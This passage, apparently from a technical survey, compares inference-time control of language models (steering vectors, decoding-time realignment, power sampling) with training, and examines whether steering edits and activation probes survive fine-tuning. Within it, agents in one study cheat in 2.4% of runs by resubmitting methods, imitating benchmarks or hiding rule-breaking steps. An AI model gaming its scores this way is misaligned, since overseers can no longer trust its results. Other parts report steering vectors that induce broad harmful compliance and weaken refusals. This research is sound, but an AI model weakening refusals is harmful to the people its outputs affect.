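For Qwen3-4B, the search found a program that reruns layers in two places, one near the middle of the network and one later, and combines the passes with a more elaborate rule. Accuracy on 4,145 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, rose from 63.81% to 65.48%. However, 829 of these questions had guided the search. On the other 3,316, accuracy rose from 63.93% to 65.35%, while Fixed Loop reached 65.26%, or three fewer correct answers.

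The published figures imply that the searched program beat Fixed Loop by about 1.8 points on the questions that guided the search and by 0.1 on the rest. Rerunning layers therefore seems to help, but most of the search's apparent advantage over the hand-designed loop was overfitting. The extra passes also take computation, which the Qwen3-4B experiment did not measure. Searches of 80 candidate programs took 3.4 to 7.2 hours on one GPU.

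The search model could also write code to inspect activations while a program ran, much as AutoTTS's agent could read traces. In an image-generation experiment, a search without this information produced a fast program that scored 8.1 points lower on image composition than the one found with it, but used about 40% less computation. Each version of the search ran only once.

### Why the evidence is mostly about accuracy and cost

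In all three projects, people chose what the program could do and how to score it. Grand and colleagues provided the library of commands and the example programs. For AutoTTS, people provided the five actions, the limit of 64 attempts, the stored data, and problems with known answers. The agent could not have added a steering vector, because none of its actions allowed it.

Maths problems suit this kind of search because a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. Scoring politeness or honesty would need a judge model, and a search that tries many programs can find one that exploits the judge's mistakes, as with the over-optimised rewards discussed earlier. Voting is also less useful for behaviour, since two polite replies rarely use the same words.

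AutoTTS can test candidate programs on stored responses because its actions never change what the model would have written. A steering vector or a new temperature would change the text, so each candidate program that used one would need new responses. Stored responses would still be enough for a program that only chooses among finished answers.

DisCIPL comes closer to controlling behaviour because it controls the form of a response. Its programs can also use a judge model's ratings as weights, but the experiments tested only rules that code can check. *Evolving Loop Programs* includes one test of instruction following, on Dory1.0-4B, a model trained with repeated layers. On held-out prompts, the best program raised the score from 79.30% to 79.48%, practically no change. None of the three projects tested whether its programs affect honesty, refusals or other safety behaviour.

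### Agents that work on behaviour

AI agents have designed methods for changing a model's behaviour, but the clearest example changes the weights through training rather than controlling the model at inference time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran them for about 30 minutes each and shared the results.

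The scoring could also suit a search for control programs. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.33. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced general knowledge, maths or instruction following, and kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

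For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved on the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The agents developed these methods on several benchmarks, and methods they developed on only one did not generalise. The best methods also beat experienced researchers' proposals on all seven problems that had them. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of about 150.

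Agents that can see their scores may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate a benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. A search for control programs would also need to detect and exclude cheating, especially if a judge model gives the scores.

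Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods proposed for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and that Claude used activation steering where the standard approach uses prompting. The steering seems to have been used only to produce training data, so the final model runs without it.

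## When training and inference-time control produce the same behaviour

When an agent uses steering to write training data, training on that data carries the inference-time change into the weights. In theory, KL-regularised RLHF is interchangeable with reward reweighting at inference time, because both have exactly the same target distribution.

### Applying the same reward twice

RLHF and reweighting both approach the optimum given earlier, $\pi^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, but RLHF does so by changing the model's weights, while reweighting does so during generation.

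A developer might also tune a model with a reward and then steer the tuned model with the same reward. The tuned model is now the controller's reference model, so

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi^*(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent doubles, as if the developer had applied the reward once with half the $\beta$. The table continues the earlier example with three one-token answers and $\beta = 0.5$.

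| | Reference model | RLHF or control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Probability of B (reward 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Probability of C (reward 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Expected reward | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Expected reward minus 0.5 × KL | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The second application raises the reward further but makes the original objective worse, leaving it only slightly better than with no tuning. The controller's penalty covers only divergence from the tuned model, not how far training has already moved that model. To keep the intended strength, the developer has to split it between training and control so that $1/\beta_{\text{train}} + 1/\beta_{\text{control}} = 1/\beta$. For example, training and control with $\beta = 1$ each would together match a single application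 with $\beta = 0.5$.

In practice, training usually stops short of the optimum, so some extra control may only make up the shortfall. But if the reward model is flawed, doubling the exponent also doubles the incentive to exploit its flaws. A token-by-token controller also needs a value function that predicts how the tuned model will finish a response, and one trained on the original model's completions may predict this wrongly.

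### Changing the strength after training

An operator who has both the original and the tuned model can change $\beta$ without using the reward again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved that the optimum for $\beta/\lambda$ is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

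For each token, they approximate this by blending logits:

$$z' = \lambda\, z_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}$$

This formula gives the reference model at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which gives the last column of the table above. The formula is the same as for guiding a large model with two small ones, except that here the guided model is also the untuned model in the pair.

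To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained separate summarisation models at several values of $\beta$ and compared them with blends. A judge model preferred the blends and the retrained models to the reference model at similar rates, even when $\lambda$ was well above 1. The blends showed that the original $\beta$ of 0.1 was too high, and the retrained models confirmed this.

Setting $\lambda$ too high damages the text. When a user asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and refused at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$ it still refused, but ran words together, as in "circumstanceshould".

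Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for generation. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using blends to find a good $\beta$ and then training one model at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the blended probabilities, so training replaces the inference-time control.

### Does DPO act like a steering vector?

The argument that it does starts from the last step of generation. A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with that token's vector $e$ in the unembedding matrix. Its log-probability is this logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. For a preferred token $w$ and a rejected token $l$, the normalising terms cancel:

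$$\log \pi(w \mid x) - \log \pi(l \mid x) = \langle h,\, e_w - e_l \rangle$$

If $h = (2, 1)$, $e_w = (1, 0)$ and $e_l = (0, 1)$, the gap $h \cdot e_w - h \cdot e_l$ is 1. Adding half of $e_w - e_l$ moves $h$ to $(2.5, 0.5)$ and widens the gap to 2. DPO trains the model to widen this gap, so its gradient with respect to $h$ points along $e_w - e_l$, as a steering vector might.

Raina and colleagues used this identity in 2025 to describe DPO as steering. Jafari and colleagues derive it again and point out its limits. The identity follows from the softmax alone, so it holds for any model with this kind of output layer, regardless of how it was trained. The direction also depends on the pair of tokens. For example, "Sure" against "Sorry" gives a different direction from "Paris" against "Beijing". Using a single direction for a whole dataset therefore requires the further assumption that training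 shifts activations in about the same way for every example.

For two whole responses, the identity is exact only at the first token where they differ. After that, the model's input differs between the two responses, so the hidden states differ and the normalising terms no longer cancel. DPO also changes weights rather than adding to $h$ directly, and the same weight change can affect $h$ differently in every context.

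Jafari and colleagues argue that a single fixed direction carries too little information for behaviour that depends on context. MetaSteer, their DPO-trained adapter, therefore changes the attention matrices. For one attention head, ignoring token positions, the adapter changes the score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ by

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, z_i M z_j^\top$$

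Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two tokens' activations, $d$ is their length, and $M$ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. Because both activations appear in the formula, the same adapter has a different effect on each pair of tokens.

The MetaSteer paper tests how much its method differs from ordinary steering by comparing the method's average change in activations with the difference-of-means vector for 150 concepts. The two were more alike for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, than for changes such as how to frame an argument. A fixed vector may therefore be a reasonable substitute for preference training on some behaviours but not others.

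MetaSteer's results on agents are less convincing than its text scores. Jafari and colleagues steered agents towards five emotions in two games about dividing money and checked whether their choices shifted in the same direction as people's do. Across six models, MetaSteer scored between 15 and 22 out of 30, where random guessing would average about 15. It beat an earlier method on five of the six. General knowledge scores changed by less than one percentage point, but the adapter sometimes weakened refusals when the steering concept was harmful.

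### Comparing weight updates with vectors

*Why Steering Works* compares training and steering by what they add to a layer's output. Fine-tuning the layer adds $m(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$, LoRA adds $mBAh$ and a steering vector adds $m\Delta b$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $m$ is the strength. Only the steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

The paper varied $m$ for all three on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using pairs of answers in which one expresses a concept and the other does not. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. "Utility" depends on their total probability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the odds are 3 to 1 and the total is 0.04. If strong steering changes them to 0.006 and 0.0001, the odds rise to 60 to 1 but the total falls to 0.0061.

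The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of intervention. Preference rose roughly linearly at low strengths and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined on either side. The paper suggests that strong interventions push activations outside the region that later layers can handle, and it proposes a training objective, SPLIT, to increase preference while protecting utility.

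Models with similar curves may still write different answers. The utility measure also counts only the two given answers, so a steered model that writes a different but equally good answer gets a low score.

### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

A more direct test is to extract a vector from a fine-tuned model and see whether it has the same effects as the fine-tuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the surprising finding that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly.

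They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the differences in their activations at each layer:

$$v_\ell = \text{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)$$

Adding these vectors to the original model made it comply with harmful requests in all 16 categories tested, although the vectors came only from coding requests. In about half the categories, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model did. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also produced broad misbehaviour.

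The steered model's harmful answers contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned model's, and it answered some requests that the fine-tuned model refused. It may sometimes have gone further partly because Cao and colleagues added the vectors at three times their measured size, which resembles setting $\lambda$ to 3 in decoding-time realignment. At still higher strengths, the text became incoherent and the rate of coherent harmful answers fell.

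The tests also consist entirely of harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusals would score highly. Cao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even random vectors can weaken refusals. The results show that a fixed shift in activations can reproduce much of the harm, but they are weaker evidence that it reproduces everything the model learned.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

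A developer can also train the vectors with the reward that would otherwise train the weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* adds one vector after every layer and freezes everything else. The model tries each maths problem several times, and reinforcement learning adjusts the vectors to make correct answers more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, this trains 131,072 numbers instead of 8 billion.

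The table shows accuracy on MATH after training on problems from the same collection.

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51 | 44.48 | 51.39 | 53.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73 | 70.44 | 65.27 | 69.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 27.39 | 22.05 | 24.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51 | 52.39 | 50.81 | 50.40 |

The vectors achieved between 80% and 116% of the gain from training all the weights. LoRA, whose effect can vary with the activations, closed most of the remaining gap on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but less than half of it on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that the models could already reason and that training only amplified this ability. However, it assumes without proving that a vector can't create new abilities. The reward also required the answer to be in a box, so scores near 1% before training probably partly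 reflect the answer format, and some of the gain may come from learning to use a box.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone achieved more than half of the gain from full training. It worked mainly by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", but the last-layer vector helped much less.

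Vectors at earlier layers affected more than the opening of the response. The vector at the second-to-last layer also made words such as "calculations" more likely than "solution", perhaps preventing the model from finishing too soon. When the models sampled at temperature 1, no single-layer vector matched a full set of vectors.

### Can sampling replace reinforcement learning?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it already favours, a better sampler should have the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole response to a power, usually 4, and sampling from the result:

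$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha = p(y)\, e^{(\alpha-1)\log p(y)}$$

The right-hand side is again the RLHF optimum, with the model's own log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$. Power sampling can therefore match reinforcement learning only to the extent that the model already assigns correct answers higher probability.

Lowering the temperature is different from power sampling. Suppose opening A leads to one response with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.6^4$, so it picks A 16% of the time. Power sampling weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$, so it picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete response.

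Computing this exactly would require summing over every possible ending. Karan and Du instead generate a block of text, pick a random earlier position, and rewrite everything after it. They then decide at random whether to keep the new version, with a better chance of keeping it if the model assigns it a higher probability. They repeat the rewrite and the decision ten times per block.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The GRPO training here used only maths.

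| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on maths and science and beat it on programming. But lowering the temperature alone produced more than three quarters of power sampling's gain on maths.

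Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a harder test with newer models and longer answers. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train their own versions of the base models, and also tried a mixed decoder that runs the base model and the RL model at every step. If the two disagree about the most likely token, the decoder uses the RL model's choice. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

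| Test and model | Temperature 0.6 | Greedy | Power sampling | Mixed decoder | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4B | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 85.25 | 84.37 |
| AIME 2024, 4B | 10.00 | 16.67 | 9.58 | 23.13 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2025, 4B | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 21.04 | 22.92 |
| AIME 2024, 8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 27.08 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025, 8B | 20.83 | 23.33 | 20.42 | 25.42 | 26.25 |

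Power sampling helped slightly on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems, where it nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition or without an answer. This is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's output distribution, at least with these sampler settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

The mixed decoder recovered 90.5% of the 4B model's gain across four years of AIME problems while using the RL model's token at only 4% of positions. Those few tokens affected the rest of the response. The base model averaged 3,248 tokens per response and the RL model 6,504, while the mixed decoder, at 6,217, wrote almost as much as the RL model.

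As with the last-layer vectors, part of the gain came from the opening, and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of it. The later choices mattered more, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's top choice scored 14.74%, compared with 18.44% for the RL model's choices.

The mixed decoder and the RL model had similar accuracy, but given 256 attempts at each problem, the decoder solved 67.5% of problems at least once and the RL model solved 61.4%. Sampling most tokens from the base model seems to preserve variety that reinforcement learning removes.

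### Distributions that a vector cannot reach

A fixed vector is more restricted than the mixed decoder, which can change the logits differently in every context. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study vectors added just before the unembedding matrix, with a separate vector $u_t$ for each response position. They note that the RLHF optimum generally lies outside the set of distributions these vectors can produce.

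For example, suppose a model picks A or B at random twice and earns a reward of 1 if the two letters match. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal distribution produces a match 73% of the time by making A more likely after A and B more likely after B. A vector for the second position shifts the logits by the same amount whichever letter came first, so it cannot make both changes. Favouring A at both positions would produce more matches, but the KL penalty would outweigh the extra reward. The best vector is therefore zero, which leaves matches at 50%.

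Entesari and colleagues therefore look for the reachable distribution that is closest to the optimum in KL divergence. They approximate the penalty at each position by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, u_t^\top F_t u_t$$

The matrix $F_t$ measures how much each direction changes the token probabilities, so the penalty is small for a long vector that barely changes them. Given the text so far, the penalty is half the variance of the changes in the logits. The approximation is accurate only for small vectors.

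The method optimises new vectors for every prompt by generating responses, scoring them and adjusting the vectors. On models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, it found the response with the highest average reward in six of seven settings, with diversity and coherence similar to best-of-N. It generates as many responses as best-of-N but needs extra computation to optimise the vectors.

### Paying once or at every use

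Training takes a lot of compute at the start, while most of these controls add compute to every response. Karan and Du calculate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical answer of 679 tokens. With the same block size, this multiplier grows in proportion to the answer's length, reaching about 85 for a 6,500-token answer.

Faster samplers reduce the cost. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, multiply the low-temperature probability of each token by an estimate of how likely its continuations are:

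$$\zeta_t(v) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[p(\text{rest} \mid x, y_{<t}, v)^{\alpha-1}\big]$$

This plays the same role as the soft value function in reward reweighting. Estimating it from short trial continuations reportedly cuts generation time by more than a factor of ten. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewriting approach but concentrates on positions where the model is uncertain. This is up to 12.6 times as fast, with 75.8% accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

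Training takes less computation overall than inference-time control once the model has given enough answers. Suppose a reinforcement learning run has 500 steps with 2,048 responses each, the batch size that Sinii and colleagues used, for a total of about a million responses. The original power sampler adds the equivalent of 7.8 responses to each short answer, so its extra text would match the training run's output after about 130,000 answers. Updating the weights also takes computation, so the break-even point is higher than that, but a busy service would still reach it quickly.

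Fixed vectors are an exception because adding them takes almost no compute, and an operator can write them into the model's bias terms. Training can also increase the compute needed for every later use. In the AIME experiments, the RL model wrote twice as many tokens as the base model, so each answer took roughly twice as long to generate.

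## What later fine-tuning does to a control layer

A company might steer a model towards brief answers and later fine-tune it on customer-service conversations. The effect on brevity depends on whether the control is outside the model's weights or embedded in them. If the control is external, such as a value function or a vector added during generation, the company can use it unchanged with the fine-tuned model or refit it. If the company has embedded the steering in the weights, fine-tuning acts on the same matrices that contain the edit, and there is no separate controller to keep or refit.

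### An old value function on a new model

Because a value function predicts how one particular model will finish a response, fine-tuning that model can make the predictions wrong. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

$$V(c) - q_{\text{new}}(c) = \big[V(c) - q_{\text{old}}(c)\big] + \big[q_{\text{old}}(c) - q_{\text{new}}(c)\big]$$

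Here $c$ is the prompt and the response so far, $V$ is the value function's prediction, and $q$ is the true probability that the old or new model will reach a correct answer. More data and better training can shrink the first bracket, but the second bracket would remain even if the value function had been perfect for the old model.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model succeeds 80% of the time after opening A and 60% after opening B, and that after fine-tuning it succeeds 50% of the time after A and 70% after B. The old value function is now 30 points too high on A and 10 too low on B, so it steers towards the worse opening. If it were 30 points too high on both, the choice of token would not change, because the softmax cancels anything added equally to every candidate. That error would still affect a rule that steers only when predicted safety falls below a minimum, because the rule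 would stop steering too early.

Qiao and colleagues trained a value function on one model's solutions to maths problems with images, then applied it to a weaker 2-billion-parameter model. They estimated the true success rate from 16 continuations of each partial solution. The value function's predictions were too high on average, especially on a set of problems unlike the training data. But the weaker model was not a fine-tuned version of the first, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes a model better at the task, a value function trained before it will probably predict success rates that are too low.

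Reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by updating the value function during training. The value function's training targets typically come from the current model's responses, so they change as the model does (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). An external controller has to be updated separately. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) describes a way to retrain a value function that guides a model with fixed weights. It repeatedly generates responses using the current value function and retrains the value function on them. The same loop should work after fine-tuning, but every round needs new responses and rewards.

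Guide models may transfer more easily, since they do not have to predict how the larger model will finish. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, trained a network to predict how post-training changes a small model's logits. The network also worked on models from the same family that had been pretrained further. They call it a value network, but it adjusts logits directly, as a guide model does.

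### Controllers that read activations

Some steering rules use the model's activations to determine when or how strongly to steer, often through a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal on two chat models, then changed the models but kept the probes fixed. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

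Probe AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, and in 54% after LoRA on a compressed model. Compression alone caused a drop that large in only 1% to 3% of cases. Across all updates, privacy probes had large drops most often, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples about refusal lowered the score of similar probes by 8.1 points.

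The information usually remains in the activations, but in a different form. Duan found that retraining probes on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the old and new models on the same prompts, fitting a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. Duan did not test steering.

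Refitting is less reliable for sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, define the cost of keeping an old one as the extra reconstruction error compared with the best refitted one. For a simplified, linear autoencoder, this is

$$S = L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{refitted}} = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\big]$$

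where $P$ projects activations onto the directions that an autoencoder keeps and $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the covariance of the new activations. Suppose activations have two dimensions with variances of 4 and 1, and the autoencoder can keep only one. It keeps the first. If training swaps the variances, the old autoencoder loses 4 and a refitted one loses 1, so the cost is 3.

Gupte and colleagues trained two models for five rounds on text that each model had generated in the previous round, and trained matching copies on real text. On Pythia-160M, the old autoencoder became steadily worse on the models trained on generated text. Refitting it mostly restored reconstruction. Classifiers that used all the features also recovered, but those that used only the top few remained worse. Refitting can spread one feature's information over many features without affecting reconstruction, so a controller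 that amplifies one feature could fail even though the autoencoder still reconstructs well. On Gemma-2-2B, the results varied by layer and measure.

This training was much harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of the copy trained on real text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a sparse autoencoder trained on the pretrained Gemma-2-2B worked almost as well on the chat version. Replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.886 on the chat model and 0.863 on the pretrained one.

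Even a refitted controller can lower a model's accuracy if it decodes the model's activations poorly. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B a list of names and tasks, added distracting text and asked for one person's task. A probe, refitted at each pretraining checkpoint, decoded the answer from the activations. When its answer differed from the model's output, the program steered the model towards the probe's answer. Steering lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% after 8,000 training steps, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% after 143,000.

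At the earlier checkpoint, steering towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, but steering towards the probe's answer fixed only 56. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference comes from cases where the probe is wrong. The model already responded to steering, but the controller often steered it towards the wrong answer.

### Fine-tuning a model with embedded steering

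Glass and colleagues provide the most direct test of embedded steering. They edited five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, making one version of each that answered more briefly and another that refused harmful requests less often. They then trained all the weights of each edited model with SFT or RLHF.

To embed the brevity steering described earlier, they changed each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

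$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^\top W$$

$d$ is again the brevity direction, and $a$ is the layer's strength. If a layer's output has a component of 2 along $d$ and $a$ is 0.5, the edit raises that component to 3. A component of zero stays at zero, so this kind of edit can strengthen brevity only where some is already present.

Preservation measures how much of the effect remains after training. For mean response length $L$,

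$$P = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{tuned}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{steered}}}$$

A value of 1 means training kept the whole effect, and 0 means length returned to its original level. Qwen3-14B averaged 30.8 tokens before steering, 17.1 after steering and 26.8 after SFT. Its preservation is therefore (30.8 − 26.8)/(30.8 − 17.1), or 0.29. For refusal, the same formula uses the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

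| Model | Brevity after SFT | Brevity after RLHF | Reduced refusal after SFT | Reduced refusal after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.03 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

RLHF left both steering effects almost intact, while SFT restored much of the refusal that steering had removed and, in two models, most of the length. Qwen3-14B's brevity figure is low partly because its answers are short and steering had removed only 13.7 tokens.

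Preservation can also include changes caused by training rather than steering. RLHF shortened the unsteered models' answers too, which reduced steering's advantage from 47.1 tokens to 36.5, so about 77% of steering's contribution remained by this comparison. Glass and colleagues do not report the length of unsteered models' answers after SFT, so the Llama values above 1 may mean that SFT itself shortened answers.

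Glass and colleagues did run the equivalent check for refusal. SFT on unsteered models raised the average refusal rate only from 90% to 94%, while SFT on steered models raised it from 6% to 61%. They attribute this to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of the SFT examples (roughly 260 of 262,144) were refusals, while few examples worked directly against brevity. This explanation fits the averages but does not explain why SOLAR-10.7B lost its brevity too. They did not vary the share of refusals, which would test the explanation directly.

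The results cannot show whether SFT or RLHF disrupts embedded steering less, because the two used different datasets and training settings. SFT ran for 1,024 steps and RLHF for about 420, and SFT's learning rate was ten times higher.

### The behaviour returned but the edit stayed

The obvious explanation for the return of refusal is that SFT undid the edit. Glass and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the weights had moved back along the steering direction:

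$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steered}}\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{original}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steered}}\|}$$

If a brevity edit raises this length from 10 to 14 and fine-tuning lowers it to 13.98, $\rho$ is 0.005, or half a percent of the way back. Because $\rho$ compares only lengths, they also measured how much of the edit $E$ the fine-tuning update $U$ cancelled:

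$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

For instance, if the edit adds (1, 0) to a pair of weights and fine-tuning adds (−0.01, 0.5), the reversal is 1%, although fine-tuning has also moved the weights by 0.5 in a perpendicular direction.

Across all 20 runs, $\rho$ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even where behaviour returned completely. It changed the steering direction about 2.9 times as much as a random direction, but mostly without moving the weights back towards their original values.

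Refusal therefore returned through some other mechanism, so an operator who finds the edit in the weights cannot conclude that embedded steering still works. The edit's survival is less surprising, because the update along the steering direction averaged only 1.2% of the size of the original weights along it, which was probably too small to undo the edit.

The experiments do not identify the other route. Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices that contained the edit and did not reapply the steering vector after training. They suspect it would no longer work, because the model no longer relies on that direction. If so, refitting would have to find a new direction, and a single direction might not be enough. They recommend steering at inference time where possible, since the operator can recompute the vector after each training run.

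### From chat to agents

A vector can need recalibration even if the weights stay the same. An AI agent's prompt contains tool descriptions, format rules and a growing record of earlier steps, all of which change the activations. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) took vectors fitted in ordinary chat and applied them at many strengths in both chat and agent settings. The vectors changed how often the models refused requests. Pinto fitted a curve to each set of results to find the strength that produced half the maximum effect.

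| Model | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength as agent | Agent relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.76 | 17.53 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.01 | 20.64 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

The strengths are on a different scale for each model, so only the last column can be compared across models. A strength that works in chat could be too weak for a Llama agent and too strong for a Gemma agent.

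Earlier work summarised transfer by dividing the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat at one strength. For Qwen2.5-7B, this ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.84 depending on the strength, so the model could appear far more responsive as an agent than in chat, or slightly less responsive. Llama's ratio was almost exactly 1 at a strength of 9 because both curves had flattened out, so it did not reflect the 21% increase in the half-effect strength.

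Only Llama shifted upward reliably, and its confidence interval just included zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. Pinto also excluded one result for OLMo-2-7B because the agent's text had collapsed at high strengths, which made the fitted curve show a large false shift. An attempt to predict the shift in advance also failed. The measure used had ranked the first five models perfectly, but it predicted an upward shift for Gemma, which shifted downward.

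### From pretrained models to chat models

Vectors can also survive much more training than a single fine-tuning run. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, took difference-of-means vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and applied them to its later versions. They rescaled each vector to suit the model they were steering:

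$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

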